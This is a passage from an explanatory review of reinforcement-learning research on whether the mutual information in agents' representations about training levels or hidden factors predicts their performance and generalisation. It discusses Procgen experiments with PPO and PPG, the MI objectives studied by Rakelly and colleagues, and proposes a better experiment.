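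Write $L$ for the level and $|L|$ for the number of training levels. If returns vary over a range of width $D$, centred on zero, Garcin and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{generalisation gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

They derive it from an earlier bound on the information that the policy's behaviour carries about the level. The policy acts only on the representation, so the data-processing inequality extends that bound to $I(Z;L)$.

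With 200 training levels, a representation that identifies every level carries $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats about the level, so the generalisation gap can be at most $0.23D$. If it carries 1 nat, the limit is $0.1D$, and if it carries none, there is no gap. These are upper limits, so an agent with a lot of information about the level may still have a small gap.

PPO trains two networks, one that chooses actions and one that predicts future return. The second is usually called a critic, but "value network" avoids confusion with the critics that score true and shuffled pairs. The two networks often share an encoder, but Garcin and colleagues gave each its own. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, whose levels are randomly generated, and estimated MI with nearest-neighbour methods from 4,096 time steps per agent.

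Giving PPO's policy and value networks separate encoders improved its scores on both training and unseen levels. Compared with a shared encoder, the policy's encoder carried 20% less information about the level, while the value network's carried 35% more. This fits the networks' different tasks. The policy only needs enough information to accept or reject the part being inspected, while the value network also needs information about how many parts remain, which differs between levels, to predict the return.

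The policy's encoder also carried 96% less information about its own next representation. So agents improved while the part of the network that chose their actions kept less information about how the environment changes over time. Garcin and colleagues added the encoder's information about its next representation to the information that two successive representations carry about the action taken between them. They found no significant correlation between the total and performance.

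Information about the level didn't always predict performance either. The table shows how much level information the policy's encoder retained from the observations. MICo is an extra objective that arranges representations according to differences in future return. PPG is a variant of PPO that periodically trains the policy's encoder on large batches of data to predict returns.

| Agent | Level information retained | Performance |
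|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared encoder | 65% | Lower than with separate encoders |
| PPO, separate encoders | 52% | The standard for comparison |
| PPO, separate encoders, with MICo on the policy's encoder | 85% | MICo generally lowered it |
| PPG, separate encoders | 76% | Higher than PPO |

Among the PPO agents, those that retained less information about the level tended to do better. PPG, however, retained more than standard PPO and still did better. Garcin and colleagues attribute PPG's advantage to its large, varied batches, which encourage the encoder to learn things about future returns that hold across levels. A high score for level information may therefore indicate overfitting but does not prove it.

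An agent that encodes a hidden factor such as mass necessarily has some information about which level it is in. Suppose half of 200 levels have a light ball and half have a heavy one. One agent recognises every level, so it has 7.6 bits of information about the level. Another infers only the mass from the ball's motion, which gives it 1 bit about the level because the mass rules out half of the levels. Both agents have the full bit about mass on the training levels, so measuring that information there cannot distinguish them. On new levels, the first agent may have no information about the mass, while the second still has the full bit. It therefore makes sense to measure a score on unseen levels if it will be used to predict generalisation.

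The same study found that an agent's behaviour can raise its MI. With separate encoders, the policy's encoder had 37% more information about future returns, but it retained almost the same share of the information in the observations (90% compared with 89%). The observations had become more informative because the value network had influenced which situations the agent sought out.

### Why the results disagree

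The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Haninger and colleagues and Miller and colleagues asked whether informed agents perform better on their task. Hjelm and colleagues and Garcin and colleagues also asked whether informed agents do as well on unseen tasks as on training tasks. Information about the hole's position can help a robot insert a peg without narrowing the gap between its performance on training tasks and on unseen ones.

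The relevance of the information probably matters more. A robot can't insert a peg without finding the hole, and a robot hand can't rotate two balls without some information about where they are. In SEGAR's game, the agent may be able to reach the goal by pushing repeatedly, without knowing the mass precisely. The critic's score also counted information about factors that had little effect on reward, such as the mass of an object far from the ball's path.

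Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, showed how much a single missing factor can cost. They used a simple game in which the agent catches falling fruit, with or without a gripper that has to be open. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on their output. Each encoder maximised a different kind of MI:

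- One maximised the information that successive representations carry about the action between them. The agent doesn't control the fruit, so this encoder represented the fruit's position poorly, and its agents learned more slowly and earned less.
- Another maximised the information that one representation carries about a later one, ignoring the action. A single action determines whether the gripper is open, so its current state doesn't help predict its later state. A probe could decode the gripper's state only about as well as chance, and the best an agent could do was move under the fruit and open the gripper at random.
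- The third maximised the information that the current representation and action together carry about the next representation. Its agents did at least as well as agents trained from reward alone in both versions of the game.

Rakelly and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, the third objective always preserves enough information to learn the best policy, whatever the reward, but the other two objectives don't guarantee this. In one example with four states, a representation that merged two of them maximised the second objective, but an agent using it could earn only half of the best possible return. Whether the gripper is open is at most 1 bit of information, so an encoder that omits it but records more detail about the background could easily have higher total MI and produce a worse agent.

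Pooling the factors can also hide the one that matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Haninger and colleagues also pooled their factors and found a strong correlation. But they had fewer factors, and they estimated MI, which doesn't saturate as critic accuracy does. SEGAR combined many factors with a score that saturates, so its method was probably the least sensitive.

The studies also differed in how varied their agents were. Haninger and colleagues compared encoders whose penalties differed by a factor of 100, and the T-Maze results ranged from untrained networks to optimal ones. In SEGAR's main experiment, all the agents used the same algorithm and had finished training, and they differed mainly in how many tasks they had trained on. A narrow range of agents can hide a real relationship between MI and return. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 across a wide variety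 of agents, it would be about 0.32 among agents whose MI varies only a quarter as much, with everything else the same.

The choice of estimator explains less than one might expect. MINE is known to be noisy, yet it produced clear correlations in both the peg and T-Maze experiments. Noise weakens correlations, but it would not erase a strong one. If half of the variation in agents' scores is estimation error, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42. Systematic errors can be more damaging because they can reverse a ranking, as may have happened with KSG in Bounce.

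The results suggest that agents do better when they have more information about a factor the task requires them to use. They don't support a general rule that agents with higher total MI perform or generalise better. Even the positive results mostly compare agents that also differ in other ways, such as their training objectives.

A stronger test would vary how much information agents receive about a hidden factor. A researcher could hide the ball's mass in SEGAR, allow the agent one test push and one main push, and train 100 agents, each with a randomly chosen amount of noise in the images of the test push. Less noise would give an agent more information about the mass without changing anything else about its training. The researcher could then score each agent on mass alone, using unseen tasks, and check whether agents with higher scores stop the ball closer to the goal.
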